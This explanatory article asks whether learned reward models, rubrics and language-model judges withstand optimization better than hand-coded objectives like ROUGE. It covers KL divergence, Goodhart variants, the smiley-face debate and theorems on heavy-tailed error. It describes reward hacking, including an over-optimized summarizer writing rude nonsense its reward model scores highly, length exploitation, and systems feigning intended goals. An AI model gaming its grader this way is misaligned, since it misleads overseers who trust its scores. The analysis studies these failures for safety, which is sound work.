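# Whether learned value concepts withstand optimization better than hand-coded objectives

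## What is compared, and what it means to withstand optimization

Machine learning systems improve at a task when a training procedure adjusts them, or a selection procedure picks among their outputs, to raise a score. The true objective is what the designers want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. The score is a proxy for the true objective, a number that a computer can easily produce many thousands of times.

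The proxy can be a hand-coded objective, which is a rule such as the points in a game or the number of tests a program passes. It can also be a model trained on examples and human judgements to do the grading. A learned grader makes it possible to use an open concept, which is a criterion stated in broad, ordinary words, such as "helpful", for which nobody has a formula. Both kinds of proxy match the true objective only partly, and a system that searches hard for a high score can find where they differ from it. Whether learned graders withstand this search better depends partly on what counts as withstanding it.

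### One task and several proxies

Summarization is a convenient example because researchers have scored it in nearly every way available. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their true objective, which no formula computes, was a summary that faithfully conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary.

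The standard rule for the task is ROUGE. *ROUGE* (2004), the paper that introduced it, defines several measures that count the words, word sequences and word pairs a machine's summary shares with summaries people wrote. Anyone who reads the rule can predict two of its failures. Suppose the human summary is "My fridge broke a month ago and the landlord hasn't repaired it." The same words in scrambled order get a full score on the version of ROUGE that counts single words. The accurate paraphrase "The owner of my flat is ignoring a dead refrigerator" scores low because it shares only "the", "my" and "a".

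A reward model replaces the rule with a prediction of human choices. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, in each of which a paid labeler picked the better of two summaries. They then took a language model that could already summarize, gave it an extra output that yields a single number r(y) for a summary y, and fitted that number to the labelers' choices through the formula

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

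Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A summary that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeler's choice, so each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with the largest changes where the model had the order wrong. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

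The reward model learns the open concept from the labelers' choices. Their instructions listed qualities such as essence, clarity and accuracy, with a warning that there are no hard and fast rules for trading one off against another. The choices were also noisy, so a reward model can learn the labelers' errors along with their standards. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

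With a language-model judge, designers state the criterion in words instead of using comparisons. A general-purpose language model then applies the criterion to each response, relying on what it learned about those words in earlier training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models such a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term for features such as length or flattery, and random noise. A search for high scores will raise whichever part is easiest to raise, which may not be the true reward.

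Designers can also split the criterion into a list of items, called a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. For the fridge post, one item might be "mentions that the landlord has not made the repair" and another "adds no fact that is not in the post". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the practice to Constitutional AI, an earlier method that steers training with one fixed set of principles for all tasks.

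These proxies form a range from explicit to open, according to how much people write down and how much a model fills in.

| Proxy | What people supply | What a model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap rule | The whole formula, plus reference summaries | Nothing |
| Rubric | Each item and its weight | The decision whether each item is met |
| Language-model judge | A criterion in broad words | The meaning of the words and their application |
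| Reward model | Choices between pairs of responses | The whole mapping from response to score |

Many working systems combine components from different points on the range. Stiennon and colleagues trained with a reward equal to a learned score minus a penalty for straying from the original model, which people wrote as a formula. Their instructions for separate 7-point quality ratings also mixed judgement with rules. For example, a summary containing anything absent from the post could score at most 5 for accuracy. When a mixed objective fails, one has to identify which component the search exploited before counting the failure against rules or learning.

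### Three ways to search against a proxy

Best-of-n is the simplest form of search. A model writes n responses to the same prompt, the proxy scores them all, and the highest-scoring response is the output. The model does not change, so the method can only find responses that the model already produces occasionally.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model. After many rounds, the model may regularly write things that the original would almost never have written and that are absent from the reward model's training data.

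In direct search over inputs, someone holds the grader fixed and edits the input a word or a pixel at a time, keeping the edits that raise the score. This needs no model to write responses. If the grader is a neural network, its gradient (the rate at which the score changes with each part of the input) shows which edits to try. The result can be an adversarial example, an input that the grader misjudges though a person would not. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe research on such inputs as very closely related to their work on reward models, which uses best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

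### How much search: KL divergence

To say that a proxy fails "after a lot of search" one needs a unit. The usual one is KL divergence, which compares an optimized model π with the starting model π₀:

KL = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A value of zero means that the two models produce the same responses with the same frequencies. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* considers the case of sampling from the starting model until a response falls in a chosen set, then keeping that response. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so it is 6.9 nats for a set with a probability of one in a thousand.

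For best-of-n there is a short formula, and the derivation takes only a few steps. For each response, let u be the share of the starting model's output that the proxy ranks no higher. A single random draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹ where the single draw's density is 1. The average logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u, and for the best of n draws the average of log u is −1/n. Hence

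KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000. Sixty times as many samples add only about four nats, so best-of-n suits light optimization and developers use reinforcement learning for stronger optimization.

The formula assumes that ties and repeated samples are rare. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is an upper bound on the true KL divergence. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. At n = 1,000, every response must therefore have a probability far below one in a million. Free text of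 a few dozen words will often meet this condition, but a yes-or-no answer cannot. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same expression as a bound, along with bounds for other measures of divergence.

KL divergence can be used to compare optimization pressure within one search method but not across methods, as Gao and colleagues explain. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, for instance by choosing different synonyms, which increases KL divergence without changing either the proxy or the true value. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats. In practice, reinforcement learning reaches a higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so 10 nats corresponds to different amounts of effective pressure in the two methods.

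Low KL doesn't guarantee safety either. If the starting model would write a particular response once in a billion times, and a new model writes it once in a thousand times but otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is about 0.013 nats. If the proxy gives that response a score of one million, the average score rises by about a thousand. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proves that when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than exponentially, the average reward can become arbitrarily high at arbitrarily low KL.

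Best-of-n is practical for comparing a rule with a learned grader because it uses only the order in which each proxy ranks the responses. The two scores therefore do not need a common scale, although ROUGE measures the share of overlapping words and a reward model's score has no natural unit. Using the same starting model and the same n also applies practically the same amount of search to both proxies.

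### Goodhart's law and four senses of "withstand"

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities.

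In machine learning the corresponding failure is reward hacking, in which the system raises the proxy without serving the true objective. If the proxy is hand-coded, researchers often call this specification gaming. Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains on the proxy lower the true objective. Usage varies, and *RubricArmor* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for cases in which the true objective falls. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues optimized one model very hard against an early reward model. Given a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the model described a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, then added a string of question marks and a rude plea for help. The output kept the gist of the post but was a terrible summary, and the reward model scored such text highly.

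Goodhart's law applies to every measure, including rules and learned graders, but it doesn't specify how quickly a measure fails under optimization, so a comparison has to examine how each one fails. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. To plot that pattern, researchers need to measure the true value. Human labelers can do this, but they are expensive. Many experiments instead use a gold reward, a stronger grader that stands in for the true objective and that nobody optimizes. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold grader and trained smaller reward models on its labels. This method is cheap and repeatable, but it leaves out any mismatch between the gold grader and what people want.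 It could also make learned proxies look better than they are, since two learned graders may share errors that a rule does not make.

Another measure is the height of the peak, meaning how high the true value climbs before it starts to fall. It matters most to developers who can check the true value during optimization and stop in time. A proxy can still do better than another on this measure even if the true value later collapses.

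The position of the peak is the amount of search at which the true value stops improving. It matters when nobody can track the true value during training and the stopping point has to come from past experience. OpenAI reported that in the settings it had studied, including summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

Height and position can favour different objectives. For example, a checklist might raise a model's win rate against human summaries from 50% to 55% and keep it there however hard the model optimizes, while a reward model might raise it to 70% early on and then lower it to 20%. These numbers are invented, but the dilemma is real. A team with good human evaluation should prefer the reward model, while one that intends to optimize without supervision should prefer the checklist.

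Another measure is how far the proxy ends up above the true value. If the final gap is large, people who trust the score will be badly misled, even if quality has not fallen much. Measuring the gap requires a common scale. Gao and colleagues created one by shifting and rescaling their reward models, but a ROUGE score and a human preference rate have no shared unit unless one is converted into the other. *Rubric Dropout* avoids this problem by having the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses. A judge that is always slightly generous raises its whole curve by a constant, so the warning sign is a gap that widens during training. The experiment also tracks the fraction of rubric items that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects, a direct measure of apparent false positives.

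Finally, an objective that withstands a weak optimizer may fail against a more capable one that finds exploits the weaker one missed. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model's gold score rose less before peaking, but both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence and ended with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Greater capability did no extra harm in this comparison, but two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a grader on purpose, and warned that their results may not hold for models that can.

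## Arguments about whether a learned concept of value survives search

The dispute over whether a powerful optimizer would defeat a learned grader is older than reward models. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed that designers of highly intelligent machines should have them learn to recognize human happiness instead of giving them written laws. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a powerful machine would satisfy the learned recognizer with objects that no person would call happy. Later writers have mostly refined one of these two positions.

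### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Hibbard objects to controlling machines with laws because laws have loopholes. He starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and rank that duty above obedience. Laws are ambiguous, so someone has to apply them with judgement, and Hibbard feared a machine that would look for gaps like a super-intelligent lawyer. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he argues that laws are no safeguard if the machines interpret their own, and that the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human interpreters.

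Hibbard's alternative has two stages. Fairly simple machines first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers then fix what these machines learned as the values of a more complex machine, which receives positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative when they are not. The first stage trains a grader for an open concept, and the second optimizes against it. Hibbard also wanted machines to predict future happiness and to value health and wealth. He warned against reducing these values to one number such as average happiness, since a machine might then gain from the deaths of unhappy people, which would raise the average.

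In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy such a recognizer (quoted in Hibbard's reply, 2003). In his 2006 draft chapter, he replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy. His 2008 essay *Magical Categories* gives the fullest version of the argument, starting with a count of possible concepts. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept of "smile" can include or exclude each of them, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any realistic set of labelled photographs rules out only some of these.

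Suppose the positive examples are three smiles and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A concept that covers only human smiles and one that also covers molecular smiley faces fit these labels equally well, because the training set contained no molecular smiley faces. Which concept the learner acquires depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others.

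Yudkowsky then argues that this bias may not match what people want. A person rejects the molecular face at once, but does so using values that weren't needed to label the photographs. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was publicly disputed. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody then was on life support and the question had no influence on the labels.

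The remaining premise is that tests on a weak machine won't reveal the problem. A weak machine can obtain smiles only by pleasing people, so the grader and the true objective agree in every test its designers run. They diverge once the machine can manufacture its own inputs, and by then the designers may be unable to correct it. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) applies the same scenario to any algorithm that learns values from labelled examples.

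*Magical Categories* also raises a separate objection, in which the recognizer identifies smiles without error and the machine wires people's faces into permanent smiles. The learned concept has survived search, but smiles were a poor proxy for what Hibbard wanted. More training data might help with the molecular faces but not with the wired ones, which require a better criterion.

### Whether the reply misstates Hibbard

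Hibbard (2006) complained by email that Yudkowsky had misrepresented him in three ways in a draft chapter. First, Yudkowsky followed Hibbard's words with a story about an army neural network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to detect cloudy weather, although Hibbard had never proposed using such a network. (Yudkowsky says the story may not be true.) Second, Yudkowsky assumed a poor implementation. Hibbard wrote that by the time anyone could build a super-intelligence, machines would recognize human expressions more accurately than people do, and molecular pictures would not fool them. Third, Yudkowsky ignored Hibbard's 2004 design, in which the recognizer keeps learning and receives reinforcement when the people it currently recognizes agree with it.

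Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the problem affects supervised learning in general and that Hibbard had not named an algorithm that avoids it. He argued that even a network the size of a galaxy could have learned the same wrong boundary around the tanks. He added that the machine does not review its grading code and reject it if it looks wrong, because that code is what the machine runs on. He later argued that a machine that continually relearned could still mass-produce things that its own recognizer would classify as programmers saying yes.

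Hibbard fairly complains that the quotation omits his warning against a single number. His claim about accuracy is a weaker defence. Accuracy is normally an average over the inputs a grader usually receives, but Yudkowsky's scenario concerns an input the optimizer chose because the grader scores it incorrectly.

Hibbard gave the better defence in his 2003 message. He wrote that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world that connects happiness with family life, freedom, work and friends, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, but nothing in his model of the world leads him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He does not explain why a machine rewarded by a recognizer would develop that kind of attachment instead of a preference for recordings.

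In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different flaw. The machine would increase its reinforcement by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face claim mistaken, though now moot. The flaw he accepted resembles the wired-faces case, where the grader recognizes its target correctly and the optimizer changes the people.

### The argument that value is fragile

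The reference entry *Complexity of value* claims that a page of Python could not encode the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. Taken alone, that claim favours learning, because a trained model can store far more detail than a programmer could write down. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* adds that losing a single part of that detail can be fatal. He writes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail.

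Yudkowsky supports this with three imagined minds, each with nearly all of human value. One lacks boredom, so it replays a single optimized experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels the thrill of discovery without discovering anything. The third places no value on subjective experience and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, although he is unsure that such a mind is possible. He adds that value would survive the loss of some parts, but that there is more than one part whose loss alone would destroy it.

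Each of these minds is missing a whole component. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AGI, notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. If someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. Carlsmith looks for an argument that would support this and finds the best candidate in extremal Goodhart, a variant of Goodhart's law:

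1. Within a limited range of options, the proxy and the true objective are correlated.
2. Extreme optimization searches a much larger range, where the correlation breaks down.
3. The highest-scoring option in that range is therefore no better, in expectation, than a random one.
4. A random arrangement of matter and energy is worth almost nothing.

Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, since its defenders would need to explain much more about when and why the correlation in step 2 breaks down. He also points out that the argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends endorse endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of ideal experiences inside a simulation. If small differences in values are ruinous under extreme optimization, these people's ideal futures are worthless by Yudkowsky's standards, and perhaps most people's ideal futures are worthless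 by one another's standards. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to accept that some differences in values are not ruinous even under heavy optimization, so the size and kind of difference matter.

### Grace's answer from human faces

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that dropping boredom from human values could be disastrous but doubts that a system that learned those values would drop it. She compares values with faces. A face without a nose no longer looks human, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning faces are fragile too. Yet the website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows faces generated by a neural network, almost never produces one without a nose. She includes eight of its images, which she did not cherry-pick, though she admits she once saw a face made of neon green goo. She suggests that people leave out boredom when they try to write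 down human values from memory, much as a child drawing a face from memory leaves out the nose.

A hand-coded objective typically errs by omitting a component. One learned from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and Yudkowsky's three minds provide little evidence about errors of that kind.

Grace supports the analogy with an argument about the distance between human values and the values a machine learns. Different people, and perhaps one person after different courses of reflection, already hold different values, so human values occupy a region and the distance does not have to be zero. She says that more data reduces the distance, while having only a finite number of examples increases it. The distance could also be arbitrarily large if training produces a system with unrelated goals that only pretends to have learned the intended ones. Otherwise she expects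 it to be small, and she says she cannot describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.

### Sampling a concept and maximizing a score

In the comments on her essay, several readers replied that a face generator is a poor analogy for a model of human values used as an objective. The generator turns random noise into images that resemble its training data, and it succeeds if typical outputs look right. The value model has to score outcomes, and an optimizer then looks for the outcome with the highest score. The corresponding test for faces would be to search for the image that a face classifier rates most face-like. Experience with maximizing classifier scores suggests that this image would not look human.

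Likewise, the most likely text under a model of human essays is not the best essay, and it may be a single word repeated over and over. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a measure of quality that stays accurate for unusual essays, including ones written to exploit it.

A grader can be accurate on ordinary outputs and still fail when a search selects the outputs it scores highest. Suppose that one in a million of a model's ordinary outputs is nonsense that the grader scores above every good output, and that the grader ranks everything else correctly. A single sample will almost certainly be fine. The highest-scoring of 1,000 samples will be nonsense about 0.1% of the time, the highest-scoring of a million 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of ten million more than 99.99% of the time, even though the grader's error rate is the same in all four cases.

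The reply rebuts the inference from "a network can learn what faces look like" to "it is safe to maximize a learned score", but not other parts of Grace's argument. One defender pointed out that she never claimed that face classifiers withstand attack, only that learned models do not leave out important features. In the same essay, Grace also doubts that useful AI systems will be extreme maximizers. If maximization makes slightly wrong goals disastrous, it will also cause smaller unwelcome surprises for users, which gives buyers a reason to prefer milder systems.

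Another commenter proposed combining the two jobs. An image generator can steer toward a high classifier score while staying close to the images it learned from, and a planner could do the same with plans. Developers apply this principle with reward models when they penalize a model for straying from the original. The objection is that this method sacrifices quality for typicality. It loses little quality with faces, because they are common in the training data, but a plan better than anything people have tried is by definition untypical.

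Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply instead that he always expected a capable machine to understand human values and doubted only that it would care about them. His 2008 text is harder to read that way, because he calls the real problem "one of communication", meaning how to convey the boundaries of a category such as "good". If labelled data now conveys those boundaries much better than he expected, part of his case is weaker. But a model's knowledge of those boundaries protects an objective only if the score depends on it. Using a language model as a judge is meant to create that dependence, though it does not settle whether the resulting score survives search.

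### Turner and Wentworth on what has to be robust

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the question "Is value fragile?" is underspecified. He sees fragility as how much worse the outcome becomes when someone alters a system's goals, which depends on the alteration and on what the system does with the altered goals. Changing a model's training data is different from deleting a term in a finished formula. The same flawed score does less harm in a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 5% of ordinary options, than in a system that always picks the highest-scoring option. Two people can therefore agree on every error in the score and still disagree about fragility because they have different optimizers in mind.

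John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, would keep the optimizer out of the definition and ask under which measures of distance value is fragile. Two goals that seem close to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, so Grace's d has no definite size until someone chooses a measure. He offers a toy model. Near the best possible state of the world, the true value is roughly

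u = u_max − ½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …),

where dᵢ is the distance from the best state in direction i and λᵢ is how much people care about that direction. If optimizing a proxy moves the world two units in a direction where λ is 0.01, the loss is 0.02. The same move where λ is 10 costs 20. A written list that omits boredom leaves the optimizer free to move in a direction with a large λ. A learned score may be nearly right in every direction that its data covers and arbitrary in the rest. Wentworth says the model has a long list of problems. One is that it describes only small departures from the best state, while a galaxy of smiley faces is very far from it.

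Wentworth wants designers to look for a concept's "True Name", his term for a mathematical formulation that stays correct however hard someone optimizes for it. Turner doubts that one exists for human values, even inside a human brain. He values candy, but a search for whatever most strongly activates the brain circuits behind that preference would probably find some strange stimulus rather than candy.

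Turner instead proposes an agent that has values and does not try to maximize any grader's verdict. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care about plans that she would evaluate as hard work, her evaluation has to be right about every plan he can think of, because he will look for the one she overrates most. If she makes him care about working hard, he has no reason to look for ways to fool himself, because he would then do less work. His values can also be imprecise, since someone who cares slightly more about grades than about learning still does well at school.

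Critics answer that an agent with values still searches among plans, and that its values may lead it to favour a plan that people would find plainly bad. Turner accepts that such mistakes will happen but expects them to be milder when nothing is searching for them. He describes how training might instil such values, starting with rewarding a pretrained model, and acknowledges that his account leaves questions open.

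Turner's position is partly a concession about the graders compared here, since he agrees that an agent that maximizes an imperfect evaluation will exploit it. Best-of-n maximizes the grader's score from outside the model, whatever values the model has. Reinforcement learning leaves more room for his view, because the grader's scores shape the model only through the responses it produces in training. A grader error that affects none of those responses does no harm. But training may also shift the model toward responses that the grader misjudges.

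### What experiments can check

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) remark in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leads readers to expect a lot of evidence. Nobody can run the experiment with the galaxy, but several premises of the dispute also apply to existing graders.

The most direct test is to optimize hard against a learned grader and look at the highest-scoring outputs. If Hibbard was right about accuracy, these outputs should look like good cases. If Yudkowsky's example of molecular faces is the better guide, they should look like nonsense to a person. They could also be fluent and appealing but false or useless, which would suggest that the grader had faithfully learned a preference that people show but would not endorse. That result would resemble the wired faces, and copying the same preferences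 more accurately would not prevent it.

A test of whether better learners leave fewer exploitable errors would hold the search fixed and vary the grader's size and training data. Grace expects the distance to shrink with more data, while Yudkowsky argued that making a model larger does not necessarily move a wrong boundary. How much the grader improves also matters. In the one-in-a-million example, making the error a hundred times rarer allows a hundred times as many samples at the same risk, but under best-of-n that is only about 4.6 more nats.

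One commenter on Grace's essay predicted that if a face generator kept training against a classifier that had stopped learning, its images would drift away from human faces. If fresh labels prevent that drift, a grader that keeps learning, as in Hibbard's 2004 design, could withstand much more search than a fixed one. Another commenter predicted that an image generator trained on everything except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces when a classifier steered it toward them. If so, staying close to familiar outputs protects a learned grader mainly when the desired result is already familiar.

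## Mathematical results on optimizing an imperfect score

Several kinds of error in a proxy can make true value fall while the score rises, and they call for different remedies. Theorems help to separate these errors because each theorem states what it assumes about the error. Few of them assume anything about whether people wrote the proxy or a model learned it, so they bear on that comparison mainly through the kinds of error that hand-written rules and learned graders tend to have.

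### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways that optimizing an imperfect score can fail into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. In a regressional effect, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, where tall players are better than average but the tallest is rarely the best.

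In an extremal effect, the link between score and goal breaks down outside the familiar range. Carlsmith considered this breakdown in the argument about fragile values. The link may have been only an approximation, as when a straight line fits a curve over a short range. The unfamiliar cases may also follow different rules. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its highest readings no longer predict damage in the usual way.

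A causal effect occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as a teacher would by altering grades. Gao and colleagues describe how this can happen with reward models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a system optimized against it then writes longer answers that are no better.

An adversarial effect requires another agent with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

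Both rules and learned graders are vulnerable to all four. A programmer who scores summaries by word overlap because it tracks quality in ordinary summaries is relying on an observed correlation, just as a reward model does.

### Independent noise reduces the gain without reversing it

Regressional effects are unavoidable, since every inexact measure contains some error. Suppose that the proxy score is S = X + Z, where X is the true value and Z is noise. Both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and Z is independent of X. The best straight-line prediction of X from S has slope Cov(X, S)/Var(S). Independence makes Cov(X, S) equal to Var(X), and for normal variables the straight line gives the exact average:

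E[X | S = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Let Var(X) = 1. A response with a score of 3 then has an expected true value of 2.4 if Var(Z) = 0.25, and 1.5 if Var(Z) = 1. The same search also yields a higher average true value when the proxy is less noisy. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so best-of-1,000 yields an average true value of 3.24 with a perfect proxy, 2.90 with a noise variance of 0.25, and 2.29 with a noise variance of 1.

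More search never lowers the average true value in this model, because the slope is always positive. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain experiments in which average true value falls as the search continues. A single choice can still turn out badly. *Embedded Agency* suggests correcting the scores with Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying each one by the slope. That corrects the estimates but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search still picks the same response.

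### Heavy-tailed error and the limits of a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that low KL divergence does not guarantee safety when rewards are heavy-tailed, and derives the effect on the true value.

The proof moves a small probability, c/t, onto outputs that score above a high threshold t. The average score rises by at least about c. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

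(c/t) · log(1 / P(score > t)),

where P(score > t) is the probability that the original model's output scores above t. If that probability shrinks exponentially, as e^(−t), the logarithm equals t and the cost stays near c nats wherever the threshold is. If it shrinks only as 1/t³, the logarithm is 3 log t and the cost falls toward zero. A gain of 10 points then costs at most 0.03 nats at t = 10,000, and at most 0.0004 nats at t = 1,000,000.

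The true value gets no such boost if it is light-tailed, because a tiny KL divergence can then barely change its average. The proxy's average can therefore grow without bound while the true value's average stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues find the same pattern without any KL limit, in a search that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. It may peak before falling back, but in the limit it does not end up below where it began. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, stronger optimization raises the true value indefinitely.

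El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes this as a progression in which optimization is useful while the goal has the heavier tail, then becomes useless and later harmful as the error's tail grows heavier by comparison.

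Heavy tails require a score with no effective ceiling. ROUGE and the share of tests passed are bounded between 0 and 1, and a language-model judge's grades may be bounded between 1 and 10. A game's running total of points and a reward model's raw output may be unbounded. The theorem therefore separates bounded scores from unbounded ones, and each group includes both hand-coded rules and learned graders. Capping a score removes the problem but can create another. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

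The theorem also shows only that bad low-KL solutions exist, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings, but producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search could cover only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it may have missed a heavier tail. Still, heavy tails are a doubtful explanation for the falls that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error in those reward models depends on the true value.

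### Errors that depend on the true value

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of true value and its errors are light-tailed, yet optimizing it still gives disappointing results. The true value X is normally distributed with variance 1. The proxy adds noise with variance 4 to the scores of mediocre options, those with X between −1 and 1, and scores all other options exactly.

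The average true value falls from 0.74 among options that score at least 1 to 0.57 among those that score at least 2 and 0.34 among those that score at least 3. Really good options are rare, and lucky mediocre ones increasingly crowd them out. Kwa and colleagues put the eventual limit at zero, but direct calculation gives 1, because the mediocre options closest to X = 1 need the least luck to reach a very high score. With either limit, extreme selection cannot raise the average true value above the mediocre range.

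Bayes' rule would help here by discounting the scores of options with noisy grades, but designers would have to know which options those are. A reward model's errors are probably largest on responses unlike its training data. A test suite's errors are also uneven, because it detects exactly the faults it checks for and misses the others. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the weak and strong cases without assuming independence, which makes the theory more applicable to such graders.

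### Attributes that the score leaves out

Optimizing a proxy with no noise can still lower true value if the proxy omits something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes. People want more of every attribute, but the robot's proxy counts only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources for an attribute the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimizing.

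Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. As an illustration, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

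| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early gains are real because the system began with too little revenue and engagement. The final loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Roughly, the main theorem is that if gains elsewhere cannot compensate indefinitely for an attribute that keeps falling, then optimization can push utility below any given level, provided the attribute's minimum is low enough.

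This result gives the clearest reason here to prefer a learned grader, because such a grader is more likely to misjudge a component's weight than to omit it. In the recommender example, if the proxy gives diversity and well-being half their correct weight, the highest-scoring state has a true utility of 19.0, only 5% below the best possible. If the proxy gives them a tenth of their correct weight, the true utility is 15.5. These figures support Grace's side of the dispute about fragile values.

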